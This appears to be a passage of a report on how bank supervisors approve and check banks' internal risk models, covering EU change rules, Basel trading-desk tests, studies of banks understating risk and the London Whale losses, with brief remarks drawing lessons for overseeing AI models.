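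Investigators can look for evidence that the bank uses the model in everyday decisions. The bank should rate a borrower before a loan officer approves the loan. Its lending policies should refer to those ratings, for example by setting lower borrowing limits for riskier companies. Staff who monitor existing loans should hear promptly when a borrower's rating worsens, and senior managers should receive regular reports that use the model's estimates. The ECB also suggests using the estimates to price loans, but a bank that doesn't can explain why.

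The test gives the bank a reason to want accurate estimates. If the bank rates a weak company as safe in order to reduce its capital requirement, its loan officers may lend that company too much at too low an interest rate. Loan officers who know the borrowers may also notice ratings that make no sense and tell the people who maintain the model.

This incentive is stronger the more closely the bank's internal figures match those it gives the supervisor. The ECB lets banks adjust the official estimates for internal use, for instance by removing a safety margin, if they justify and document the difference. It also accepts that banks use probability of default (PD) more widely than loss given default (LGD) in their decisions. McNamara and colleagues report that some banks complained that closer scrutiny had forced them to run parallel models, one for actual use and one for regulators. For those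 banks, the use test would provide much less protection.

### When a bank changes an approved model

Banks regularly add new data to their models, correct faults and replace methods, so a supervisor needs a rule for when an approved model has become a different one. Under EU rules dating from 2014, a bank needs permission for a material change. It must give two months' notice of some smaller changes and can report the rest afterwards. During the notice period, supervisors can object that the bank has misclassified a change.

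In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for banks across the EU, proposed a revision to the rules for assessing whether a change to a bank's risk model is material, and sent it to the European Commission for endorsement. The *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) relies more than the existing rules on how far a change reduces a bank's "risk-weighted exposure amounts", which are its loans and other exposures scaled by their estimated risk. The bank's capital requirement is a percentage of these amounts.

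| What the bank must do | When |
|---|---|
| Get permission | The change cuts the bank's total risk-weighted amount for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or the part covered by the model by at least 15%; or it is fundamental |
| Give two months' notice | The change cuts the part covered by the model by at least 5%, or is on a list of important changes |
| Report afterwards, at least once a year | Any other change |

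For example, a bank might have a total risk-weighted amount of €200 billion for credit risk, including €20 billion from a mortgage model. If a change to the model lowers the mortgage figure by 3%, to €19.4 billion, the bank would normally report it afterwards. An 8% cut, to €18.4 billion, requires two months' notice. A cut to €16.8 billion requires permission because it lowers the mortgage figure by 16% and the total by 1.6%, and either reduction would be enough to require it.

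Only reductions in the capital requirement count towards these thresholds. This makes sense because banks have an incentive to understate risk, but a change can make a model worse without reducing the requirement. The EBA therefore treats some changes as fundamental whatever their effect on capital. One is replacing a simple regression, which estimates risk as a weighted sum of a few facts about the borrower, with a neural network, which would be harder to interpret and challenge. Another is a change that greatly alters how the model ranks borrowers, though the bank itself defines how large the alteration has to be. The ECB (2025) had already added guidance on machine learning to its guide.

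Numerical thresholds give banks a reason to divide a large change into small ones. In the mortgage example, a bank might try to make four cuts of 4% instead of one of 16%. The EBA's draft requires banks to group modifications of the same kind and assess them as a single change, unless they belong to a project that takes longer than a year and follows a plan the bank has sent to its supervisor. The ECB also tells banks not to combine unrelated changes to offset a reduction with an increase. A bank that is unsure which category a change belongs to has to choose the strictest one that might apply.

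The EBA wants fewer changes to need permission because the volume of requests has strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models. It also expects new limits on banks' estimates, and on how far models can reduce the capital banks must hold, to contain some of the risk. The ECB (2026) said in a March press release that it carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025. More than 90% followed banks' requests for a first approval or a material change, which left supervisors little time to pursue their own concerns.

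Since October 1, 2026, banks have been able to start using a materially changed credit model soon after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control function must credibly confirm that the new model meets the rules, and the ECB must approve the change. An on-site investigation no longer has to come first, though the ECB can still insist on one in sensitive cases.

Until the ECB has investigated a new model, a floor limits how much the model can reduce the bank's capital requirement. If the old mortgage model required €800 million of capital and the new one implies €640 million, the bank can use the new model to make decisions, but its requirement can fall by only 2%, to €784 million. If the bank extends a model to new kinds of loans, the requirement cannot fall at all. The floor removes most of the immediate reward for understating risk and gives the bank a reason to want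 an inspection, since it can't get the rest of the reduction without one. But the floor doesn't stop a faulty model from leading the bank to make bad loans in the meantime, so the arrangement depends heavily on the bank's own controls.

### Approval for each trading desk

The 1996 backtest covers a bank's trading as a whole, so a good result can hide a poor model in one part of the business. If the currency traders make $12 million on a day when the bond traders lose $10 million, the bank records a profit and no exception, even if the model predicted that the bond traders would almost never lose more than $4 million.

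After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee redesigned the rules in its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. Under the new standards, a bank seeks approval to use its model for each trading desk, a group of traders with a defined business and its own managers. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, the bank must calculate that desk's capital requirement with the standard formula. A supervisor no longer has to choose between tolerating a weak model and withdrawing permission for the whole bank. The fallback also changes the incentive, because a desk that fails can no longer keep its low VaR figure and accept a slightly higher multiplier.

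Each desk also has to pass a profit-and-loss attribution test. A bank normally values its trades with detailed pricing systems, while its risk model uses a simplified version. The test compares the daily gains and losses the two produce for the same portfolio. For example, the pricing systems might show that a desk trading complicated options lost $2 million in a day, while the risk model accounts for only $500,000 of it. One such day means little, but if the two often disagree, the risk model is probably leaving out something that matters. The test can reveal this even in a calm year with no exceptions. A desk needs extra capital if the disagreement is moderate, and has to use the standard formula if it is severe.

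The reform also replaces VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Two desks can have the same VaR of $10 million even if one loses $11 million on its bad days and the other loses $100 million. Expected shortfall is higher for the second desk because it depends on the size of the worst losses.

Governments have been slow to apply these rules. The EU has postponed them by two years, to January 1, 2027, and in June 2026 the Commission adopted further relief that can last up to three years, according to A&L Goodbody's *Temporary FRTB relief* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) reports that the relief relaxes the profit-and-loss attribution test, among other things. The Commission wanted to keep EU banks from facing stricter rules than foreign competitors whose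 governments were expected to delay. The Commission expects Britain to apply the new rules for banks' own models from 2028, according to a Commission text published by the Council of the EU. The United States published a new proposal for consultation in March 2026.

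## Did supervisory approval keep bank models honest?

Supervisory approval did not stop banks from understating risk. Economists have compared approved models' estimates with actual losses and with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers. They generally find that banks reported too little risk, especially where a lower estimate did more to reduce the capital they had to hold. It is harder to establish whether the banks did this deliberately. The banks' record matters for internally deployed AI models because an AI supervisor would also have to rely heavily on evidence that the developer produced.

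### Two loans to the same company

Some of the best evidence comes from Germany, where large banks began switching to their own credit models in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used central bank records on 1,603 German banks, 45 of which applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's own estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans while the standard formula set it for the rest. The bank reported a probability of default (PD) for both groups, but a low estimate reduced its capital requirement only on the approved portfolios.

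Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks, and only one has approval for the portfolio that contains the loan. Both banks are estimating the same PD, so their estimates should be about equal on average, but for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they determined the bank's capital requirement. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the requirement on an unsecured €100 loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

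Borrowers in the approved portfolios also defaulted more often than the models predicted in every year from 2008 to 2012. The same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, so the financial crisis does not seem to explain the error. The approved models were somewhat better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers in the right order and still give all of them too low a PD, so a supervisor who tested only the ranking would have missed the problem.

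The understatement was worst among the loans that looked safest. For these loans, a small cut in the PD greatly reduces the capital the formula requires. Behn and colleagues divided the approved loans into four equal groups by reported PD and calculated how much capital each group would have needed if the banks had used actual default rates.

| Reported PD | Actual default rate compared with reported PD | Capital per €100 lent, using reported PD | Capital per €100 lent, using actual default rate |
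|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the part of these loans not covered by collateral, an increase of 76%. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of that.

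### Did the German banks know?

The interest rates suggest that the banks themselves thought these PDs were too low. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans in approved portfolios and 7.9% on the others, and rates in approved portfolios were still higher when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its own low PDs would have had little reason to charge more. This evidence is limited, because the researchers had to work out the interest rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

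When a portfolio gained approval, the PDs of existing borrowers did not fall noticeably, which suggests that banks did not simply rewrite the numbers. Most of the bias came from new lending. PDs for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the year before it. A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but some of the inputs depended on judgement, such as how well a company was managed. Staff could have lowered a PD without changing the model by leaving out bad news.

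There is also an innocent explanation, known as the winner's curse. When several banks make honest errors in estimating a company's risk, the most optimistic bank will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan. It will therefore accumulate borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened. But a bank that won business through optimism should have charged lower interest rates, not higher ones. The winner's curse also doesn't readily explain why banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year.

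Another possibility is that the rules were too rigid, since a bank that overrode its model too often would attract the supervisor's attention. If so, banks with more freedom should have produced better figures. Some banks were allowed to estimate their losses after a default as well as the PD, and their approved loans tended to have lower capital requirements but higher losses. This suggests that rigidity was not the cause, although the difference was not statistically reliable in the researchers' strictest tests.

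Supervisors had a harder job than the researchers. They checked hundreds of models one at a time, often with few defaults to go on, while the researchers could pool almost 238,000 records from approved portfolios. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues cannot tell from their evidence whether supervisors were naive or too close to the banks.

### Banks that are short of capital

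A bank gains most from a low risk estimate when it has little capital to spare, so several researchers have looked for bias in the estimates of such banks. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied syndicated loans in the United States, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. It used quarterly probabilities of default (PDs) from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013, and compared each bank's figure with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

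Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. Their estimates could be as much as a percentage point below those of well capitalised banks, enough to change the capital requirement on a typical loan by about a third. The pattern was stronger for large loans, which have more effect on a bank's total capital requirement, and for loans to unlisted companies. Supervisors have less public information about these companies, so they would find it harder to challenge the bank's figure.

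Banks with little capital might simply be more relaxed about risk, so Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. They found that when a bank's capital fell, its PDs fell relative to other banks'. Poorly capitalised banks' PDs also explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans. These banks apparently set interest rates using information about their borrowers that was not reflected in the estimates they gave the regulator.

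This is fairly good evidence that incentives influenced the estimates, but it doesn't show which bank was right, because the study compares the banks' estimates with one another and not with later defaults. It is weaker evidence about approval itself, because some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirement.

Trading models are easier to check against results. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses VaR figures and backtesting exceptions from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. A sound 99% model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 after that. The models overstated risk in calm markets and understated it in the crisis, when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

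The crisis doesn't explain the whole pattern, even though it surprised every bank. Begley and colleagues allowed for conditions in each quarter and for lasting differences between banks, and still found more exceptions after a bank's equity had fallen. A typical fall, of one standard deviation, led to about 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Riskier trading alone should not cause this, because a sound model would report a higher VaR for a riskier portfolio. They estimate that a bank whose equity fell this much understated its VaR by roughly 20%. The link between low equity and exceptions was more than three times as strong in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

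They also used the penalty rules to look for intent. A bank that already had at least four exceptions after three quarters could expect to leave the green zone anyway, so it had less reason to be careful. Such banks, excluding those close to the worst category, averaged 2.38 exceptions in the following quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

That comparison alone proves little, because a bad model will produce exceptions both before and after the line. The researchers narrowed it to banks with two to seven recent exceptions, whose models should be more alike, and the gap barely changed. However, only 24 of the 445 observations were just over the line, and a bank with six recent exceptions may well have a worse model than a bank with two. The result is suggestive, but the link with falling equity is stronger evidence.

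### Understating risk within the rules

A bank can do much of this without breaking a rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, looked at which permitted methods 17 large banks chose for their VaR models between 2002 and 2019. Using past market moves to generate a much wider range of random scenarios produced VaR figures about 10% higher than replaying those moves. Banks that calculated a one-day VaR and scaled it up to ten days reported about 13% more risk than banks that modelled ten days directly. Using more than the required year of past data raised the figure by about 50%.

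Banks with little equity were on average 30% less likely to choose the more conservative methods. Outside volatile periods, the looser methods did not lead to frequent exceptions, so backtesting would rarely have penalised them. There are respectable technical reasons for each of these choices. Replaying history, for instance, is simple and requires no assumption about how losses are distributed. An examiner who reviewed a single bank's choice would probably have accepted it, and the bias is visible only in a comparison of many banks.

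The penalty for exceptions doesn't seem to make banks fix their models either. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, collected banks' own reports of model revisions and found that banks with more exceptions were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. She warns that newer Basel rules halve the maximum penalty added to the multiplier. But the rules also halve the multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the maximum penalty is still a third of the basic requirement, and a penalty of that size was already too small to deter a large understatement.

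### Lower estimates may be right

The Basel Committee intended banks to benefit from better risk measurement, so a lower capital requirement after approval doesn't by itself show cheating. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) covers 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After approval, the average bank's risk-weighted assets (assets scaled by risk) fell from 51.5% to 48.6% of its total assets. With the same amount of capital, that fall would have raised its capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21%.

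The researchers considered four reasons for the fall. Banks might have moved into safer assets, measured risk more accurately, made honest modelling mistakes or manipulated their figures. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers compared the fall across banks and countries. It was concentrated among banks with little capital. It was also larger in countries where outside audits were weaker or the supervisor had many approved banks to watch, whereas honest mistakes should not depend on the level of scrutiny.

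Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose before failure at those still using the standard approach, as one would expect. It did not rise at those with approval to use their own models, and it fell at banks with approval that were also short of capital.

The evidence on safer assets is less clear. When Mariathasan and Merrouche allowed for the types of loan each bank held, the average effect of approval was no longer statistically significant, though it persisted among poorly capitalised banks. Few banks published the necessary detail, which cut the sample to 148 yearly observations. Poorly capitalised banks did not report more bad loans after approval, which could mean either that their models were good or that they were slow to admit losses. Because the study used only yearly accounts, it can show that manipulation fits the overall pattern better than other explanations do, but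 it cannot show that any particular model was manipulated.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

Supervisors can rule out differences in customers by asking every bank to model the same imaginary portfolio. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2010 and found a wide range of capital requirements, as Mariathasan and Merrouche note. In an exercise published by the Basel Committee in January 2013, 15 banks calculated the capital they would need for the same diversified set of trades. Their answers ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million.

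Part of that spread came from supervisors, some of whom had imposed higher multipliers than others, so two banks with the same VaR could need different amounts of capital. The committee's study of credit risk, published that July, was more reassuring. It attributed up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in what they owned. Thirty-two banks also rated the same borrowers. If each had used the typical estimate, most of their capital ratios would have moved by less than one percentage point, though a few would have moved by about two, which is a lot for a bank with a ratio of around 10%.

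These exercises are good at finding outliers, but they can't show that the typical bank is right. If every bank underestimates the same danger, their answers will match and all be wrong. Mariathasan and colleagues point to evidence that banks' modelling choices have been converging. Convergence makes the comparisons look better but exposes the whole banking system to the same errors.

### What the European review corrected

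The ECB went further and inspected the models themselves. Its targeted review of internal models, which ran from 2016 to 2021, involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Investigators found more than 5,000 deficiencies in models that supervisors had mostly approved years earlier. The resulting corrections and limits added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of roughly 12% for the models examined. At the basic capital requirement of 8%, that corresponds to about €22 billion of capital.

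The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models if they fixed the faults. This is the best evidence for making approval a continuing process, because the supervisor found errors, could demand corrections and changed how much capital banks needed. It also shows how little the original approvals had guaranteed. If the faults had been random, correcting them should have lowered about as many estimates as it raised, but the overall effect was a large increase. That fits the academic studies, although some of the increase came from safety margins for poor data, which don't prove that a bank had been too optimistic.

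The review took about five years and covered only some of the models in use. Behn and colleagues report that many banks each have more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them. A supervisor can't repeat an inspection on this scale every time a bank updates its data.

### Would a regulator's own model do better?

Regulators could stop banks from choosing their own models by building one and requiring every bank to use it. Behn and colleagues expect this would reduce the bias but doubt it would solve the problem. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A bank that can't alter the model can still look for customers whose risk the model underestimates.

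The United States tried a regulator's model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. In 2001 their regulator published a detailed stress test for setting their capital requirements. It estimated how many borrowers would default over ten years of falling house prices and large changes in interest rates. The companies could not choose the equations or parameters, which were public.

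*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines what went wrong with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator had estimated its default equations from older mortgages and never updated them, although lending changed a great deal in the following years, so the test increasingly underpredicted defaults. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies were still passing it a few months before the government took control of them in September 2008.

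The regulator had no capital to save by keeping the old numbers, so this failure occurred without the motive that researchers suspect in banks. Changing a published regulation takes time and invites opposition, and companies that benefit from an outdated formula have no reason to ask for a new one. German banks, by contrast, had to validate their approved models every year. A public formula prevents companies from choosing convenient parameters, but someone still has to update it.

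### The retreat from banks' own models

After the crisis, regulators let banks keep using their own models but relied on them less. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms ended their use for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Such losses are rare and sometimes enormous, so even an honest bank has too little data to estimate the worst ones well. Mariathasan and colleagues note that a single standard method replaced four earlier approaches.

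The same reasoning applies to loans that seldom default. Resti describes a 2016 proposal to bar banks from using their own models wherever defaults were too infrequent to calibrate them. Under the milder final rules, banks can still estimate how likely other banks and large companies are to default, but must use fixed values for the loss after a default. They must use the standard method for shares.

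The reforms also introduced a permanent output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. For example, if a bank's total is €200 billion under the standard formulas and €120 billion under its own models, it has to use €145 billion. At a requirement of 8%, it needs €11.6 billion of capital instead of €9.6 billion. Once the bank is at the floor, making its models more optimistic doesn't reduce the capital it needs.

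The floor works best against extreme understatement. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under approved models and 61.6% for loans under the standard formula. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the first figure was about 80% of the second, so a floor of 72.5% would not have changed it. The floor also applies to a bank's total, so a very low estimate for one portfolio can be offset by cautious estimates elsewhere. And it penalises a bank whose loans are much safer than the standard formula assumes.

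The EU began phasing in the output floor in 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary exceptions lasting longer. Britain plans to start in January 2027 and reach the full floor in 2030. Both still let banks use their own models for many loans.

American regulators have been more sceptical. Since the crisis, US law has in effect kept the largest banks from using their own models to go below the standard requirement. A 2023 proposal would have ended the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk but kept them for trading. Regulators issued a new package covering banks of all sizes on March 19, 2026, according to a post by lawyers at Simpson Thacher on Columbia Law School's blog.

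Trading models therefore still matter, and they still sometimes fail. Risk.net's *US banks’ VAR shortfalls are wrapped in a black box* counts 161 backtesting exceptions at US banks between late 2021 and early 2024, when markets were volatile. Goldman Sachs had two in the third quarter of 2024, with losses of 258% and 177% of VaR. JP Morgan had four over the following two quarters, the largest with a loss of 262% of VaR.

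None of this shows that either bank understated its risk on purpose, and outsiders have little way to find out. The banks' quarterly filings give the loss as a percentage of that day's VaR, but not the date or the dollar amount. The loss in JP Morgan's larger exception in early 2025 could have exceeded VaR by anything from $8 million to $128 million, depending on the day. The banks also calculate these losses as if their positions had stayed unchanged overnight, so the actual loss may have been smaller, or there may have been none. Supervisors receive much more detailed data, but the public has to trust that they use it.

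## What does model validation require, and why did it not stop the London Whale losses?

Supervisors can inspect only some of a bank's models, so most of the checking is done by bank staff who did not build the model, in a process called model validation. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, set out what American supervisors expected of validation from 2011 to 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with a national charter.

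Nine months later, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for the unit that invested its spare deposits. The bank's reviewers had approved the model, which seemed to halve the unit's risk overnight. One of the unit's portfolios lost $6.2 billion by the end of the year. The press called its senior trader the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

### Validating one model

SR 11-7 applies to any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, even if some of the data are expert opinions. It therefore covers far more than the models that set a bank's capital requirement. For example, it would cover a model that loan officers use to decide on applications by estimating the chance that a small business will fail to repay a loan within a year.

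The model could do harm by being wrong, or by being right but used for the wrong purpose. A loan officer would make the second mistake by using its one-year estimate to price a ten-year loan, and no amount of testing the estimate would reveal it.

The bank should keep an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. An entry for the loan model might record its purpose, its owner and the date of its last review. If the credit card department borrows the model, the inventory should show that too, or the validators may never learn about the second use. An inventory also helps a bank spot shared weaknesses. If the loan model and the mortgage model rely on the same unemployment forecast, one bad forecast will distort both.

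Validators then assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and of the evidence behind it. They might notice that the developers used only loans made between 2013 and 2019, when the United States had no recession. They might also notice that the data include only businesses the bank chose to lend to, so the model has no information about the kind of applicant the bank used to reject. Validators can find problems like these before any loans go bad.

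Once the bank starts using the model, validators have to monitor it, because conditions will change even if the model does not. For example, the bank might start taking applications online and attract much younger businesses. Validators should check whether the model's estimates still hold for these applicants, perhaps by comparing the estimates with scores from an outside credit agency. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to review each model at least once a year. It considered validation especially important in good economic times, when risk estimates tend to become too optimistic.

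Outcomes analysis, which includes backtesting, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of 5,000 loans will default in a year, or 100 loans, and 160 default. If defaults were independent, the number would exceed 125 by chance in fewer than one year in 100. But defaults are not independent, because a recession can cause many at once, so the validators would have to find out whether a recession or a flaw in the model caused the gap. If it was the model, the bank should adjust or rebuild it.

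In the model's first year there are no outcomes to analyse. For such cases, the Federal Reserve advised banks to pay more attention to the model's limitations, make sure senior managers know about them and, if necessary, restrict the model's use. For example, the bank might allow loan officers to rely on the model only for small loans until it has a year of results.

Validation achieves little if nobody acts on it, so the central idea of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which means criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has a reason to overlook faults. Even without that incentive, a validator may be unable to follow the mathematics, or may write an excellent report that the head of lending ignores. Developers can do some of the testing,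 but an independent party has to review it critically and do further work.

Under SR 11-7, banks validated their models, and examiners assessed how well the banks managed the process. The guidance did not require banks to ask a supervisor before using a new model.

### The Synthetic Credit Portfolio

JPMorgan should have been good at model validation. McNamara and colleagues note that the bank did much to spread value at risk (VaR) in banking by publishing its own method, RiskMetrics, in 1994. By the end of 2011 it was the largest bank holding company in the United States, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, often spoke of its "fortress balance sheet".

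The losses arose in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) explains that the bank held about $400 billion more in deposits than it had lent out. The office put most of this excess into high-quality bonds. Since 2006 it had also traded credit derivatives, which it later grouped into a "Synthetic Credit Portfolio".

Most of these derivatives worked like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. An investor might pay $5 million a year to insure a $100 million bond, and would receive a payment if the company defaulted. Unlike an ordinary insurance customer, the investor does not have to own the bond, so investors can also use these contracts to bet on a company's prospects. JPMorgan said the portfolio was meant to offset part of the risk that its borrowers would default. The portfolio also made between $400 million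 and $550 million when American Airlines filed for bankruptcy in November 2011.

In December 2011 Dimon and the chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told the office to shrink the portfolio, because new capital rules would make it expensive to hold. The traders were also supposed to keep trading costs low and preserve their chance to profit from bankruptcies. These aims conflicted, since selling the positions would cost money and end that chance to profit. On January 26, 2012, the senior trader, Bruno Iksil, proposed buying more insurance on risky companies and selling even more insurance on safer ones. The premiums from the sales would help pay for the purchases. The office approved the plan and began at once.

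The portfolio therefore grew when it was supposed to shrink. Its net size, the difference between the insurance the traders had bought and the insurance they had sold, rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The portfolio lost money because the insurance they had bought fell in value faster than the insurance they had sold.

### A limit, a breach and a new model

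JPMorgan limited each unit's VaR. At the start of 2012 the limit was $95 million for the Chief Investment Office and $125 million for the whole bank. From January 16 to 19 the Synthetic Credit Portfolio alone pushed VaR above both limits, and staff reported this to Dimon. Breaching such a limit is meant to prompt debate about whether to reduce the risk. On January 23 Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, instead raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. By January 27 the portfolio's VaR was $126 million, above its own temporary limit of $105 million.

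On January 30, the day before the bank's higher limit was due to expire, the office received JPMorgan's approval for a new VaR model, and reported VaR fell by half. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick 2019) describes the change as a response to the breaches. The breaches probably explain the timing, but the bank did not invent the model to escape the limit. According to Zeissler and colleagues, Patrick Hagan had developed it in October and November, before the breaches, and staff in the office already thought the old model overstated their risk.

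JPMorgan later set up a task force to investigate the losses, and in its January 2013 report the task force criticized how the bank had built and checked the model. Hagan had never built a VaR model and did not get the help he had asked for. The Chief Investment Office pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result. This may have made them more willing to overlook practical flaws that were apparent at the time.

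This was a failure of effective challenge. The reviewers did not work for the traders, and the task force did not suggest they lacked technical skill. But the unit that wanted the lower figure had a deadline, and the reviewers did not delay their approval. The deadline should have made them more suspicious, because approval would end an embarrassing breach without anyone having to sell anything.

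### The errors in the spreadsheets

The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data between them. One formula was also wrong. To estimate how much prices moved, it was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead.

For example, suppose the yearly cost of insuring a company's debt rises from 2.00% to 2.20% of the amount insured. Dividing the change, 0.20, by the average of the two rates, 2.10, gives an increase of about 9.5%. Dividing it by their sum, 4.20, gives only 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so dividing by the sum halves every measured change. A model that uses these figures will estimate volatility at half its true level, and a simple VaR estimate will also be half what it should be.

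The task force stopped short of blaming this formula for the whole fall in reported VaR. It could not tell whether the error affected every instrument in the portfolio, and it thought other changes might have offset some of its effect. Part of the fall may have been what Hagan intended, because the office considered the old model too cautious.

The error would probably have survived a review of the model's theory, because dividing by the average is a reasonable method and the fault was in the calculation. To catch such faults, SR 11-7 tells banks to validate every component of a model, including the processing. A validator who had independently calculated one day's price movements would have found them twice as large as those in the spreadsheet.

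Two other checks might have revealed a problem without anyone opening the spreadsheet. One was to compare the models. When two models produce such different figures for the same positions, somebody should explain the difference before the bank relies on the lower one. The other was backtesting, but the task force found that the reviewers had asked for little of it and had not analysed the results well enough. Under SR 11-7, such limited evidence was a reason to restrict a model's use, for instance by keeping the old model's figure for the limit while the new model was tested further.

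### Why later monitoring did not catch it

The portfolio lost money on 15 of 21 trading days in February and on 16 of 22 in March. These frequent losses did not necessarily show that the VaR model was wrong, because a VaR model predicts how large losses should be, not how often they should occur. A portfolio can lose money steadily for weeks without exceeding its VaR very often. The March losses came to $550 million, an average of $25 million a trading day, while the office's average VaR for the quarter was $67 million under the new model.

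The traders also distorted the results that anyone would have used to test the model. Dealers in credit derivatives quote a price to buy and a higher price to sell, and many firms value their positions halfway between. In late January the traders began to use whichever end of the range made their losses look smaller. On a portfolio of $157 billion, a 0.3% difference is about $470 million. A junior trader, Julien Grout, kept a spreadsheet comparing the reported values with the midpoints. The gap was $203 million on March 12 and $498 million three days later.

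Outcomes analysis depends on accurate outcomes, but the traders whose risk the model measured also supplied the prices. A group in their office was responsible for checking those prices, and the bank's controller also reviewed them, but neither objected. In July, JPMorgan had to cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

JPMorgan's monitoring should also have covered the change in the portfolio. Under SR 11-7, banks should check whether a change in exposures calls for adjusting the model or building a new one. The reviewers approved the model in January, just as the traders were starting to triple the size of their positions, and JPMorgan kept using it until May.

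### Would a better model have prevented the loss?

Other measures gave plenty of warning. One estimated how much the office would lose if the cost of insuring debt rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. The office exceeded a limit on that measure on January 6 and stayed above it until May. Another, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, estimated losses in an extremely bad year. It rose from $3.2 billion in January to $6.3 billion in late February, and the office's head of market risk dismissed the second figure as "garbage". The final loss was almost exactly that size. This is partly a coincidence, since the measure was not a forecast for 2012, but the figure deserved an investigation.

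The office's managers respected only one limit, a simple cap on the loss the portfolio would suffer if the cost of every insurance contract changed by a tenth. The portfolio broke this limit on March 22, and the next day the head of the office, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop.

By then JPMorgan could not easily get out of its positions. Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Iksil on April 6, and other investors who knew what the bank held traded against it. On the next trading day the office reported a loss of $6 million, then revised it 90 minutes later to $395 million. The final figure was $415 million, more than six times the new model's average VaR and more than three times the old model's highest figure in January. A one-day VaR is a poor guide to how much a bank can lose when it cannot sell, so even a well-built model would have given a poor idea of the eventual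 loss.

A sound model might still have made a difference in February, when the portfolio was much smaller. It would have continued to show the office over its limit, and senior managers would have had to decide in writing whether to allow the growth. Given how they treated the other warnings, they would quite likely have raised the limit again, and validation cannot help a bank whose managers ignore accurate figures.

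The unit's position inside the bank may have contributed. The task force concluded that senior managers scrutinised the unit's risk management less than that of client-facing businesses, although it managed $350 billion, nearly twice the bank's shareholders' equity. The unit got its first official chief risk officer only in January 2012, and its risk committee first met that year on March 28, five days after the trading had stopped.

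The bank's public statements also relied on the new model. On April 13, when the portfolio had already lost more than $1 billion, Dimon called the affair a "tempest in a teapot". JPMorgan's results that day showed the office's average VaR almost unchanged, at $67 million compared with $69 million the quarter before, and did not mention that the bank had changed the model. On May 10 the bank said that the new model had been inadequate and went back to the old one, which put the same quarter's average at $129 million, nearly double the previous quarter's.

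### What the examiners knew

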